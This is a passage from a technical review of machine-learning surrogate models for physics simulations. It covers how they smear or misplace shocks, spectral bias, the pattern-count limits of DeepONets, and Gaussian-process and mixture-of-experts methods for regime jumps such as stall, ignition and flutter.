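| Sharp step at 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Sharp step at a random position between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The ramp's squared error is a third lower than that of the best sharp step. The sharp step has the lower absolute error, because the median outcome minimizes absolute error, and here that is a sharp step at 0.5. A sharp field drawn at random from the possible ones has twice the squared error of the ramp. Generative surrogates produce one plausible field instead of an average, so they can look more realistic and still have a higher squared error.

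The reference solver gives the same answer every time, so the uncertainty comes from the surrogate's inputs or training data. Engineers may have left out an input that moves the shock, or run too few simulations to determine how the shock responds to the inputs they included. With enough data and all the relevant inputs, the uncertainty disappears and the sharp step becomes the best prediction under squared error too. Averaging several trained networks can bring the smearing back. If each network places the step in a different position, their mean is a staircase, which usually scores better than the individual networks because it is close to the ramp.

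The loss also gives little weight to the shock because few cells contain it. Shukla and colleagues modelled the air around a hypersonic vehicle, where the shock moves with the angle of attack. Points drawn evenly from the mesh rarely landed on the shock. A network that received only fixed coordinates averaged neighbouring shock positions into a smeared front.

### Spectral bias and missing frequencies

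Mathematicians can write any such field as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, and a sharp step needs all of them. For a field that is 1 on the first half of a repeating interval and 0 on the second half, the sum is

$$y(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin 2\pi x + \frac{\sin 6\pi x}{3} + \frac{\sin 10\pi x}{5} + \dots\right).$$

The waves that add up to a step shrink slowly, with heights inversely proportional to their frequency. A model that reproduces the frequencies up to 16 exactly and leaves out the rest explains 97.5% of the variance but has a relative L2 error of 11%. Halving the error takes four times as many frequencies, so going up to 64 reduces it to about 5.6%. The truncated sum also overshoots next to the step by about 9% of the step's height, however many waves the model keeps.

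Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies earlier and more accurately than high ones, a tendency called spectral bias. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025), a network trained by plain regression reduced its errors at frequencies 1 and 6 earlier than its error at frequency 36. *Learning Turbulent Flows with Generative Models* (2025) proves that, at the start of training on squared error, most of the signal that adjusts the network comes from low frequencies. Over realistic training times, this leaves the predicted field with too little energy at high frequencies. The proof assumes that the network's high-frequency output responds only weakly to its parameters at the start.

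Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, found that the usual explanation, in which each frequency has its own learning speed, is often wrong. They trained five models on the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the shape of a stretched string under a load. In the simplest case, where the model is a single matrix, the error at frequency $k$ shrinks as

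$$e^{-\sigma_k^2 t},$$

where $t$ is the training time and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of that frequency in the training inputs. When they trained on smooth loads with $\sigma_k^2 = k^{-4}$, frequency 10 therefore took 10,000 times as long as frequency 1. When all frequencies had the same variance, a deep network without nonlinearities learned every one of them to the limit of computer precision. The order of learning in these linear models came from the data.

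Ordinary dense networks, which have nonlinear units, instead had about the same error at almost every frequency after training. Their relative error still grew with frequency, because the true solution has less content at higher frequencies. With smooth loads, the size of the solution's $k$-th wave falls as $k^{-4}$, so an error of one ten-thousandth of the first wave is as large as the tenth wave and hides everything beyond it. Training lowered the error without changing how it was spread across frequencies. A model that leaves out some frequencies never learns them, however long it trains.

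The amplitude of the waves that make up a sharp step shrinks as $1/k$ with frequency $k$, so the same floor would equal the signal only at frequency 10,000. If the result carried over to shocks, the frequencies that a model leaves out would cause more error there than the floor. Ainslie and colleagues tested only smooth solutions, so this is a conjecture.

Each layer of the Fourier neural operator, one of the most widely used neural operators, transforms the field into waves, multiplies a fixed number of low-frequency waves by learned weights, discards the others and transforms back. According to *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators* (2026), the design discards high frequencies to save computing time and to build in the assumption that most of the solution's structure is smooth. But each layer then adds a pointwise transformation of its input and applies a nonlinear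 function, and these steps can pass on or create high frequencies. The cut-off therefore makes sharp features harder to produce, but not impossible.

High frequencies also make it harder to learn how the field depends on the input. Moving a step shifts the phase of each of its waves, so the coefficient of wave $k$ goes through $k$ full cycles as the step crosses the interval once. Learning how that coefficient depends on the input takes at least two training positions per cycle, or 32 for frequency 16. In a DeepONet, the branch network has to learn these coefficients. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that, in tests on standard equations, the branch network fitted the coefficients that vary slowly with the input and underfitted those that vary quickly.

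Not every surrogate smooths too much. Oubari (2026), in *Structured Extrema Errors in Classical Surrogates for Viscous Burgers*, tested four surrogates without neural networks on the Burgers equation, a simplified model of a fluid in which waves steepen and viscosity smooths them out. He expanded the error near each point as

$$y - \hat y \approx \alpha\,\hat y + \delta\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x} + \beta\,\frac{\partial^2 \hat y}{\partial x^2}.$$

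Getting a wave's height wrong gives an error proportional to the field's value, shifting the wave gives one proportional to the slope, and smoothing it too much or too little gives one proportional to the curvature. For the best of the four methods, a kernel method closely related to Gaussian processes, the curvature term explained far more of the error than the slope term. Points near peaks and troughs made up 24% of the grid but 41% of the largest 1% of errors. At moderate and high viscosity, this method and a linear one predicted more fine detail than the true solution contained. The test was small, with 24 training runs, and its waves were smoother than a shock in air, but it shows that errors can gather at strongly curved parts of a field without any smearing.

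### The limit on adding up fixed patterns

Lanthaler, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Reconstruction for Operator Learning of PDEs with Discontinuities*, proved that some surrogates cannot represent moving shocks efficiently, whatever their training data. The result covers every model that builds its predictions as a DeepONet does, by adding up $p$ patterns that stay the same while the input sets the amounts. Models that mix principal components do this too. Their theorem concerns the Burgers equation without viscosity on a circle. The initial state is a smooth sine wave whose position is random, and it develops a shock. At any time later than $\pi$, the average error of every DeepONet with $p$ patterns satisfies

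$$\mathbb{E}\int \left|\hat q - q\right| dx \;\ge\; \frac{C}{p},$$

where $\hat q$ is the predicted field, $q$ is the true one, and the constant $C$ does not depend on $p$. Halving the error therefore takes at least twice as many patterns.

The prediction is always a mixture of the $p$ patterns, so even a perfect branch network cannot reproduce the part of the true field that lies outside their mixtures. For a given collection of fields, the $p$ patterns with the lowest average squared error are the leading principal components. They leave an error of $\sum_{j>p}\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the share of the squared field that component $j$ captures. Because the shock is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, the principal components are sine and cosine waves. In a step, the amplitude of the wave with frequency $k$ shrinks as $1/k$, so its square shrinks as $1/k^2$, and the sum of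 the squares beyond the first $p$ waves shrinks only as $1/p$.

That sum is a squared error, so the L2 error falls as $1/\sqrt{p}$, as in the blending example. The theorem uses the absolute error. As long as the error at each point stays below some maximum, the total absolute error is at least the total squared error divided by that maximum, which gives the $C/p$ bound. For the half-and-half step above, placed at a random position, 17 patterns (a constant, plus a sine and a cosine at each odd frequency up to 15) leave a relative L2 error of 11%. Reaching 1% takes about 2,000 patterns.

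The theorem assumes a perfectly thin shock that can appear anywhere. A model needs fewer patterns if the solver spreads the shock over several cells, or if the shock moves only a short way as the inputs vary over their range. Centring the coordinates on the shock also reduces the number needed. Shukla and colleagues cite a study of gas flow through tiny nozzles in which this raised the share of the variation captured by a single pattern from 83.3% to 98.3%.

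Lanthaler and colleagues also proved that two other designs avoid this limit. Their shift-DeepONet stretches and moves each pattern depending on the input, so one step-shaped pattern can serve for every position of the shock. The Fourier neural operator avoids the limit because its nonlinear layers do not add up fixed patterns. For the Burgers problem, both can reach an error that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the network's size, and the Fourier neural operator needs only a single frequency in its layers to do so. These theorems prove that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a few hundred simulations will find it.

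The tests agreed with the theory. The table gives the median relative error over 128 test cases, measured by absolute differences.

| Test | DeepONet | Shift-DeepONet | Fourier neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-shaped wave moving at constant speed | 7.95% | 2.76% | 0.71% |
| Burgers equation without viscosity | 28.5% | 7.83% | 1.57% |
| Shock tube (gases at different pressures, suddenly released) | 4.22% | 2.76% | 1.56% |
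| Two-dimensional gas with four different quadrants | 0.89% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

On the Burgers equation, the DeepONet did worse than two ordinary image networks, whose errors were 20% and 23%. The comparison is four years old, and its test problems were simple, with one or two dimensions and regular grids. The Fourier neural operator relies on regular grids for its speed, but aircraft simulations use irregular meshes. Later work has mostly applied the lesson about moving patterns to other architectures.

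### Misplaced shocks on aircraft wings

A neural field has no fixed patterns. The one in *Towards scalable surrogate models based on Neural Fields* passes the flight conditions through a second network, which shifts the values inside each layer of the main network, so it can move a shock when the conditions change. For the airliner shape, training and tuning used 105 of the 149 simulations, with Mach numbers from 0.5 to 0.9, angles of attack from −2° to 5° and different control-surface settings. Catalani and colleagues, who built the model, examined three test cases closely.

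At Mach 0.62, where no shock forms on the upper surface, the errors were mostly at the front edge of the wing, where suction is strongest. At Mach 0.80, the network found the pressure jumps in the right places. At about Mach 0.87 and an angle of 4°, where a strong shock runs along the whole wing, the network placed the shock too far forward near the fuselage and too far back near the wingtip.

This last case is at the edge of the training data, so part of the error comes from extrapolation. The network predicts a shock in the wrong place, rather than smearing it into a ramp. The lift error averaged 3.1% over the test cases and was below 0.5% for cases well inside the training range. Lift is a poor measure of this kind of error, because the effects of a shock that is too far forward in one place and too far back in another can cancel.

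Catalani and colleagues point out that solvers themselves often place shocks in different positions from those seen in experiments. *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) reports such a discrepancy for a surrogate that matched its solver's lift, drag and pitching moment with an R² above 0.99. The ONERA baseline made a larger error at Mach 0.82, where it missed a shock entirely.

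### Designs and losses that narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is to give the network a coordinate that moves with the shock. Shukla and colleagues did this for the air density around their hypersonic vehicle. They first located the shock in each training simulation by finding the cells across which the density changes most. A separate network, ShockNet, then learned to predict the distance $d$ from any point to the shock at any angle of attack. The main surrogate receives the ordinary coordinates and also

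$$\chi = \tanh\left(\frac{d}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the thickness of the shock region. This number is near 0 at the shock and approaches 1 on one side and −1 on the other, for every angle. A pattern that jumps at $\chi = 0$ therefore serves for all of them. They also drew extra training points from the shock region and gave errors there more weight.

Most of the remaining error was in a few places near the shock, so Shukla and colleagues added a correction. One network learned to identify the points where the surrogate's error was in the top 5%, and four small networks learned corrections that a further network blends according to location. On an angle held out of training, the correction reduced the surrogate's relative L2 error from 14.5% to 11.5%. They adopted a version that switches the correction off near the shock to preserve the shock front predicted by the surrogate,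 although its total error was higher, at 12.3%.

All three versions use the shock coordinate, so these figures measure the effect of the correction, not of the coordinate. The only evidence for the coordinate's effect is the paper's statement that the surrogate did not converge without the additions. The figures also come from a single angle, and the training does not force the predicted jump to obey the physical laws that relate the two sides of a shock.

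Another approach changes the loss so that it compares differences between neighbouring cells as well as the values themselves. Taking the slope of a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so in a squared loss on slopes an error at frequency 36 counts $36^2$, or about 1,300, times as much as an equal error at frequency 1. Zafar and colleagues use a version of this for transonic wings. For each pair of neighbouring cells, their loss contains the term

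$$\left(\frac{\Delta\hat z - \Delta z}{|\Delta z| + \varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta z$ is the true difference between the two cells, $\Delta\hat z$ is the predicted one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The division stops the largest shocks from dominating the sum. Half of the cell pairs for this term come from an even draw over the mesh, and half from a draw that favours pairs with large differences. A separate penalty discourages ripples between cells, but it weakens near walls and wherever the true field changes sharply, so that it does not flatten shocks.

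A loss on the differences between neighboring cells counteracts spectral bias and compensates for the small number of cells at a shock. It does not help when the data don't determine the shock's position. Under squared error, the best prediction of an uncertain difference is its average, and these averages add up to the same ramp that a loss on cell values produces.

Catalani and colleagues added two aids for steep features to their neural field and tested each on airfoils at low speed. The first, Fourier features, replaces the coordinates with their sines and cosines, so the network starts with high frequencies available. Using frequencies ten times as high lowered the average drag error by 16%. The second is an extra input that marks the boundary layer. It equals 1 at the surface and falls smoothly to 0 a short distance away. Without this input, the drag error was six times as large, the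 network had to use the same sensitivity everywhere, and its predicted velocity showed ripples where the true flow is smooth.

Lift changed much less, because it depends mainly on the flow outside the boundary layer. Even the best version could barely rank the 200 test airfoils by drag, with a rank correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.997 for lift.

Generative models can restore detail missing from a surrogate's prediction. In *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations*, Perrone, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) studied waves travelling through a three-dimensional solid. Their neural operator systematically weakened the high frequencies. They trained a diffusion model, which generates new fields by gradually removing noise, on accurate simulations. The diffusion model then predicts each case by combining the neural operator's output with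 sensor readings at 5% or 2% of the points. This brought the frequency bias close to zero in every band.

The method has to weight the neural operator's predictions differently at each frequency. When Perrone and colleagues weighted them equally at all frequencies, the results became more accurate point by point but kept almost all of the bias. The method also needs sensor readings, so it suits events that can be measured, such as earthquakes, but not the design of a wing that hasn't been built.

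## What goes wrong when a small change of input switches the physical regime?

Some results jump when an input crosses a regime boundary, as lift does when a wing stalls. A smooth surrogate fitted across the jump is wrong on both sides of it. A surrogate fitted only to the nearest simulations has the same problem close to the boundary, because some of those simulations lie in the other regime. Models that split the data before fitting reduce the error when there are few inputs and many simulations. With ten or more inputs, they have become unstable or predicted little better than the overall average. In a 2026 study of fusion implosions, splitting the data made some predictions worse. Engineers can also run simulations to find the boundary. Recording which regime each simulation falls in works better for this than modelling the output that jumps.

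### Physical causes of a jump

Many jumps occur where two competing effects balance. In flutter, a vibrating wing loses energy to the air on one side of the boundary and gains energy from it on the other. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes such a boundary as the set of conditions at which the aerodynamic damping crosses zero. The damping changes smoothly, but the eventual size of the vibration jumps because the vibration dies out on one side and grows on the other.

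Ignition is a balance between heating and cooling. Besides their implosion simulations, Liu and colleagues used a simple model of burning fuel:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = S A\,e^{-E/T}(1-c) - a\,(T-T_0).$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $T_0$ its initial value, $c$ the share of the fuel already burnt, $S$ the temperature rise from burning all of it and $a$ the cooling rate. The constants $A$ and $E$ set how fast the fuel reacts. Cooling grows in proportion to $T - T_0$, but the reaction rate grows much faster. If cooling keeps pace, the fuel stays slightly above its initial temperature. Otherwise the heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, and the fuel burns in a burst. In 713 of the 3,000 simulated designs, the temperature reached 100 times its initial value, at which point the solver stopped and recorded all the fuel as burnt.

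As an example of contact, Betti and colleagues simulate a disc that rolls along a track with two dips and a wall at each end. Friction eventually stops the disc in one of the dips. A slightly faster launch can carry it over the hump between them once more, which moves its final position by about a metre.

For NASA's Langley Glide-Back Booster, a reusable rocket stage, the physical regime changes at the speed of sound. Its simulator takes the speed, angle of attack and sideslip angle, and returns six forces and moments. Each run takes several hours. According to *Hierarchical-Hyperplane Kernels for Actively Learning Gaussian Process Models of Nonstationary Systems* (2023), the lift changes drastically at Mach 1 in one part of the input range and is almost linear in another.

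### A smooth fit across a jump

Suppose a wing's lift coefficient is 1.2 at every angle up to a stall at 11°, and 0.8 beyond it. Engineers run simulations at 8°, 10°, 12° and 14°, then fit a Gaussian process with a correlation of 0.61 between points 2° apart. Its prior mean is 1.0, the average of the four runs. The fit matches all four runs exactly but misses the true values between them.

| Angle | True lift coefficient | Gaussian process |
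|---|---|---|
| 9° | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 10.5° | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 11.5° | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 13° | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The prediction is too low just before the stall and too high just after it. Further from the stall, it bulges too high at 9° and too low at 13°, although the runs on either side of each angle agree with each other. A smooth curve has to bulge this way to drop steeply between 10° and 12°.

The four runs would give the same results if the wing stalled at 10.1°. The surrogate would then predict a lift of 1.11 at 10.5°, almost 40% above the stalled wing's lift. As with a blended step, extra runs shrink the interval in which this can happen but don't reduce the error inside it.

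The errors come from the assumption that correlation depends only on the distance between inputs, so a run at 12° influences the prediction at 11° as much as a run at 10° does. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) points out that a single correlation length must be both long enough to smooth the data within each regime and short enough to follow the jump. The paper tests this on artificial functions of two to four inputs, in which a plane separates two smooth regimes whose averages differ by 13. The Gaussian process smooths across the plane.

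The compromise can also spoil predictions far from the jump. Flowers, Franck and colleagues (*Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, 2025) fitted a Gaussian process to 100 samples of a sine wave of height 1 that shifts upwards by 10 over part of its range. The model followed the shift only roughly and missed the sine wave everywhere, because it treated the wave as noise. Its predicted uncertainty was the same across the range, because the variance depends on where the samples are and not on local jumps between them.

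### Neighbours from the wrong regime

One remedy is to fit a small Gaussian process around each new input, using only the nearest runs. This works well inside a regime, but near a boundary the nearest runs come from both sides. The local fit estimates the typical output as a weighted average of those runs, so a few from the other regime pull the estimate towards a value that belongs to neither.

Flowers and colleagues show how hard it is to make the neighbourhood small enough to stay within one regime. For one point near a curved boundary, many of the 50 nearest runs lay on the other side, and the largest neighbourhood entirely on the point's own side had 13 runs. Fewer runs also give less information about the output within the regime.

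They then let the neighbourhood size vary from point to point. For each new input, their method finds the closest existing run, predicts that run from neighbourhoods of 12 to 160 others, and uses the size that worked best. On a test function with outputs around 0.2 in one region and 0.8 in the other, it used 43 runs for a point far from the boundary and 14 for a point near it. Some of those 14 were still from the wrong region. Predictions near the boundary fell between 0.4 and 0.6, where the true function has no values. The root mean squared error was 0.154 for a single Gaussian process, 0.151 for local fits with 50 neighbours and 0.132 for neighbourhoods of varying size. For every method, the errors were largest along the boundary.

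### Treed Gaussian processes

A treed Gaussian process divides the input space by repeatedly splitting a region in two at a particular value of one input, such as Mach 1. It then fits a separate Gaussian process in each final region, with its own linear trend and correlation settings, so runs on one side of a split have no influence on predictions on the other. Because the right splits are not known in advance, the method samples many possible trees, favours those that explain the data well, and averages their predictions.

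*Bayesian treed Gaussian process models with an application to computer modeling* (2007) introduced the treed Gaussian process model for the NASA booster, after an ordinary Gaussian process had proved inadequate. *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments* (2008) uses the same model to help choose which simulations to run next. The model can also switch to a plain linear model where the output is nearly linear, as the booster's is over part of its range.

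The booster suits this approach because a single cut at Mach 1 separates its regimes. Cuts can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. Suppose two inputs are scaled from 0 to 1 and the boundary runs along the diagonal. Dividing one input into $m$ strips and cutting across each strip once at the best height leaves a fraction $1/(4m)$ of the input space on the wrong side. Five strips make ten regions and misplace 5% of the space. With 100 runs, each region has about ten runs to learn from, and halving the misplaced share reduces that to about five. Park (2021), in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*, makes the same objection for curved boundaries, which produce many small regions with very few runs each.

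Deep Gaussian processes stretch or squeeze the input space instead of cutting it up. One Gaussian process does this warping and a second predicts the output from the result, so the second can have a gentler change to fit. *Active Learning for Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2020) tested them on the booster's side force, where they beat an ordinary Gaussian process but not the treed one. NASA's simulator is proprietary, so the test data came from an earlier treed surrogate, which probably favoured the treed model.

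Trees become impractical as the number of inputs grows, because the number of possible cuts grows with it. Adjetey and She left tree-based models out of their tests with ten or more inputs. Even with ten inputs, these models could take several hours to run and had severe trouble converging.

### Jump Gaussian processes

Park's jump Gaussian process does not map the whole boundary. For each new input $x_*$, it takes the nearest runs and divides them with a flat boundary, $\beta_0 + \beta^{T}x = 0$. It then sets the correlation between runs on opposite sides to zero:

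$$c_J(x,x') = \begin{cases} c_*(x,x') & \text{if both are on the same side as } x_*, \\ c_o(x,x') & \text{if both are on the other side}, \\ 0 & \text{if they are on opposite sides}. \end{cases}$$

Park's method chooses the boundary and the correlation settings together by maximising the likelihood of the neighbours' outputs, then predicts from the neighbouring runs on the same side as $x_*$. When all the neighbours lie in one regime, dividing them would only discard useful data, so the method also fits an undivided model to the whole neighbourhood and keeps whichever model has the higher likelihood.

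In the stall example, the jump Gaussian process could predict 1.20 at 10.5° from the runs at 8° and 10° alone. But any cut between 10° and 12° divides the four runs in the same way, so they cannot determine whether 10.5° is before or after the stall. The method therefore replaces a blurred prediction with a sharp one that is either right or wrong by the full height of the jump, and only more runs between 10° and 12° can determine which.

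Near a corner, a flat boundary separates neighbouring runs badly. A curved boundary can fit better but has more parameters to estimate. With two inputs, a flat boundary has 3 parameters and a quadratic one has 6. With ten inputs, they have 11 and 66, and 66 may be more than the number of runs in the neighbourhood.

### The robust local Gaussian process

Adjetey and She's robust local Gaussian process, from 2025, draws no boundary. It treats neighbours from another regime as outliers. Its model for the output of neighbour $i$ is

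$$y_i = \mu + \gamma_i + e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the typical output in the neighbourhood, the $e_i$ are variations with the usual distance-based correlation, and $\gamma_i$ is an adjustment that is zero for every normal neighbour. At most $q$ of the adjustments may differ from zero. The algorithm starts from the median output and repeats three steps until the result settles. It finds the neighbours that fit worst and adjusts them, recalculates the typical output, and updates the correlation settings. An adjustment can be as large as necessary, so a neighbour from the other regime loses its influence however far away its output is.

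The choice of $q$ matters most near a boundary. With two inputs, Adjetey and She compared limits of 10% and 30% of the neighbours. Inside a regime, the higher limit raised the error from 0.30 to 0.42 because it discarded good data. It lowered the error from 1.80 to 0.11 next to a simple boundary, and from 2.85 to 0.35 where several boundaries met. Their automatic rule counts the neighbours whose outputs are more than three robust standard deviations from the median. Its errors in the three cases were 0.27, 0.15 and 0.31.

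The method relies on most neighbours being in the right regime. Next to a flat boundary with evenly spread runs, at least half of the neighbours are. In a narrow corner of a regime, most neighbours can lie outside that regime, and the method could then discard the correct runs as outliers.

Adjetey and She compared ten models on four sets of real measurements: the yield of carbon nanotubes in 52 experiments, 17,519 points of an electron microscope image, 10,153 readings from corrosion sensors, and protein levels in 899 cancer cell lines. None of these data sets comes from a physics simulation, but all contain abrupt changes. The table gives the mean squared errors of four of the models.

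| Model | Nanotubes | Microscope image | Corrosion | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local Gaussian process | 1.32 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Treed Gaussian process | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Jump Gaussian process, flat boundary | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 1.37 |
| Robust local Gaussian process | 1.05 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 1.33 |

The robust model was the best or tied for best of these four on three data sets, but the treed model did better on the cancer data, which has six inputs. A deep Gaussian process had the lowest error of all ten models on the corrosion data but the second highest on the nanotube data.

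Adjetey and She also tested artificial functions with 10 to 500 inputs, using ten training runs per input. A plane divides the input space into two regions, whose average outputs are 0 and 11. With ten inputs, the jump Gaussian processes were slower and less accurate than the robust model, with errors of about 7.6 compared with the robust model's 5.57. With more than ten inputs, they became unstable. The robust model ran with up to 500 inputs and took less than half a second per prediction.

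The robust model is probably much less accurate there than it looks. Adjetey and She label their errors as mean squared errors, but the figures are probably the square roots. They also report a score for the whole predicted distribution, which for a well-calibrated bell curve is 0.56 times the root mean squared error. For the robust model, that score is between 0.54 and 0.57 times the published error in every test with up to 300 inputs. A surrogate that ignored the inputs and always predicted the overall average would have a mean squared error of about 37, or a root mean squared error of about 6. If the published figures are root mean squared errors, the robust model's error of 5.57 with ten inputs is only slightly better than predicting the average, and its error of 6.93 with 300 inputs is no better.

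We should expect a poor result because neighbourhoods are no longer local when there are many inputs. To contain 1% of evenly spread runs, a cube-shaped neighbourhood must cover 10% of each input's range with two inputs, 63% with ten and 99% with 500. With many inputs, nearly every neighbourhood therefore contains runs from both sides of the boundary, so removing outliers cannot restore a local fit.

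### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts is a set of surrogates, each trained on one part of the data, with a classifier that chooses among them for each new input. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) describes a common way to build one. An algorithm clusters the runs using their inputs and outputs together, a classifier learns to predict the cluster from the inputs alone, and a separate expert learns the output in each cluster. If the classifier chooses the wrong expert, the error can be as large as the jump. Blending the experts according to the classifier's probabilities smears the jump again wherever those probabilities are split between experts.

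Flowers and colleagues sort the runs into two groups by output alone, train a classifier to predict the probability of each group, and give that probability to a single Gaussian process as an extra input. The method assumes exactly two output levels. Two runs on opposite sides of the boundary may be close in the original inputs, but the extra input moves them apart, so they influence each other less. On the test function with outputs around 0.2 and 0.8, this cut the root mean squared error from 0.132 to 0.121. Over repeated random splits of the data, the method was the most accurate in 96 of 100 trials on that function and in 76 of 100 on a star-shaped region.

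It also performed best in 95 of 100 trials on a simulation of vehicles that carry material around a factory, but by a small margin. Even with 9,503 runs and only four inputs, neighbouring runs were too far apart for local fits to work well. The local fits did worse than a single Gaussian process trained on all the data, so Flowers and colleagues combined their extra input with a global fit instead.

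*Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) infers the number of experts from the data. Its mixture matched or beat both a single Gaussian process and a mixture with a fixed number of experts on five tests. The gains were largest where the regimes differed in their noise or in how rapidly the output varied.

### When experts reduce accuracy in fusion implosions

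Liu and colleagues tested experts on the ignition cliff in their simulated implosions, published in October 2026. Fusion produces alpha particles, which heat the fuel and speed up further fusion. The output they predicted is the logarithm of the resulting amplification,

$$y = \log_{10}\frac{Y_{\text{on}}}{Y_{\text{off}}},$$

where $Y_{\text{on}}$ is the neutron yield with alpha heating and $Y_{\text{off}}$ the yield of the same design with that heating switched off. The main database has 1,987 designs with 20 inputs each, describing the capsule's layers and the radiation that drives the implosion.

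They divided the training designs into three bands, with amplification up to 2, from 2 to 20 and above 20, and fitted one Gaussian process to each. A classifier assigns a new design a weight $w_k$ for each band. The prediction is half global and half local:

$$\hat f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_g(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k(x)\,\mu_k(x),$$

where $\mu_g$ is a Gaussian process trained on all the designs and $\mu_k$ is the expert for band $k$.

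The global model and the experts receive identical inputs, so an improvement from better inputs can't be mistaken for a benefit of splitting the data. In one version, the inputs are the design variables and simple formulas based on them. In another, they also include the surrogate's estimates of the fuel's density, temperature and pressure as it burns without alpha heating. Simulations supply these three quantities for training, but the surrogate estimates them for a new design without a new simulation. The table gives the change in mean squared error from adding experts, on random held-out designs unless it states otherwise.

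| Simulated system and inputs | Training designs | Change in error from adding experts |
|---|---|---|
| Main capsule, design variables only | 250 | 6.9% lower |
| Main capsule, design variables only | 1,000 | 14.3% lower |
| Main capsule, with estimated fuel state | 125 | 15.5% lower |
| Main capsule, with estimated fuel state | 1,000 | 0.5% lower |
| Simple ignition model, with estimated state | 320 | 14.2% higher |
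| Simple ignition model, with estimated state | 1,000 | 10.6% lower |
| Second capsule type, with estimated fuel state | 1,000 | 40.2% higher |
| Second capsule type, tested on the largest capsules | 1,000 | 12.4% higher |

For the second capsule type, which has a beryllium layer, the experts did worse than the global model in all five repetitions of both tests. Most of its designs have low amplification, and only 280 of the 3,000 simulations are in the highest band, so a training set of 1,000 would give the expert for that band fewer than 100 designs. Also, when the rise is steep but continuous, unlike a true jump, designs just outside a band still carry useful information, but the band's expert isn't trained on them.

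The classifier adds its own error, which Liu and colleagues prove is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}LD$ for any one design, where $L$ is the total weight on the wrong experts and $D$ is the largest difference between the experts' predictions. If 20% of the weight is on the wrong experts and their predictions differ by 1 (a factor of ten in amplification), the classifier can shift the prediction by at most 0.1. Better classification would not help a design whose correct expert is inaccurate.

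Better inputs helped much more than experts. With 1,000 designs of the main capsule, adding the estimated fuel state cut the global model's mean squared error by 60%, from 0.204 to 0.081. The remaining root mean squared error corresponds to a factor of about 1.9 in amplification. The reference solver may be off by a similar factor. When Liu and colleagues reran six designs on a mesh eight times as fine, the amplification changed by a factor of up to 2.5, although the median change was about 14%.

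### Why a regression model can miss the boundary

Engineers can also locate the boundary before fitting anything else, and then build a separate surrogate on each side. The usual approach fits a regression model to an output $g$ and looks for the inputs at which $g$ equals a threshold $\theta$, which mathematicians call a level set. The straddle rule chooses the next simulation by maximising

$$a(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\hat g(x) - \theta|,$$

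where $\hat g$ is a Gaussian process's prediction and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The rule favours inputs whose predicted output is close to the threshold and uncertain. Engineers run the simulation there, refit the Gaussian process and repeat. *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) follows the same general strategy with a deep Gaussian process, to estimate how likely an airfoil is to fail a requirement.

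If the output jumps, the level set (the inputs at which the output equals the threshold) can be empty. The disc in Betti and colleagues' simulation always stops in one of two dips, near 1 m or near 2 m, and the threshold is 1.5 m, the position of the hump between them. No launch leaves the disc at 1.5 m, so no input satisfies $g(x) = 1.5$. A boundary still separates the launches that end in one dip from those that end in the other, and the final position jumps across the threshold there.

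A Gaussian process's prediction, by contrast, is continuous, so it has to pass through 1.5 m somewhere between the two groups of runs, and its smoothing assumptions determine where. In the stall example, the fitted curve crosses a lift of 1.0 at 11°, no matter where between 10° and 12° the wing actually stalls. With one input, engineers could keep halving the interval that contains the stall, and five more runs would narrow it from 2° to about 0.06°. This is harder with several inputs, because every part of the boundary needs runs nearby.

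The straddle rule works better if engineers can find an output that changes smoothly across the boundary. For flutter, they could model the damping instead of the size of the vibration, and look for the inputs at which the damping is zero. Betti and colleagues note that regression can be the more efficient choice when the output is smooth.

### Sampling along the boundary

Betti and colleagues' method needs no model of the output. It labels each simulation +1 if the output reaches the threshold and −1 if it does not, and trains a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary with the widest possible margin between the two groups. The classifier's decision function is

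$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i,x) + b,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of run $x_i$ and $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. The estimated boundary is the set where $f(x) = 0$. Most of the weights $\alpha_i$ are usually zero, so only the runs near the boundary shape it.

The next simulations should fall near this estimate. Simply choosing the inputs with the smallest $|f(x)|$ tends to place them all on the same stretch of the boundary. Betti and colleagues instead define an energy

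$$U(x) = \frac{\beta}{2} f(x)^2,$$

which is lowest on the estimated boundary, and simulate particles moving through it. The force on a particle pushes it back towards the boundary but not along it, so the particle's momentum carries it along the valley. This technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, produces about 2,000 candidate inputs. The algorithm picks 5 or 10 of them that are far from one another and from earlier runs, engineers simulate those, and the classifier updates its estimate. In a timing test with up to ten inputs, generating all the candidates for a budget of 200 simulations took about a minute in total.

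They compared the methods using the $F_1$ score, which is 1 for perfect classification:

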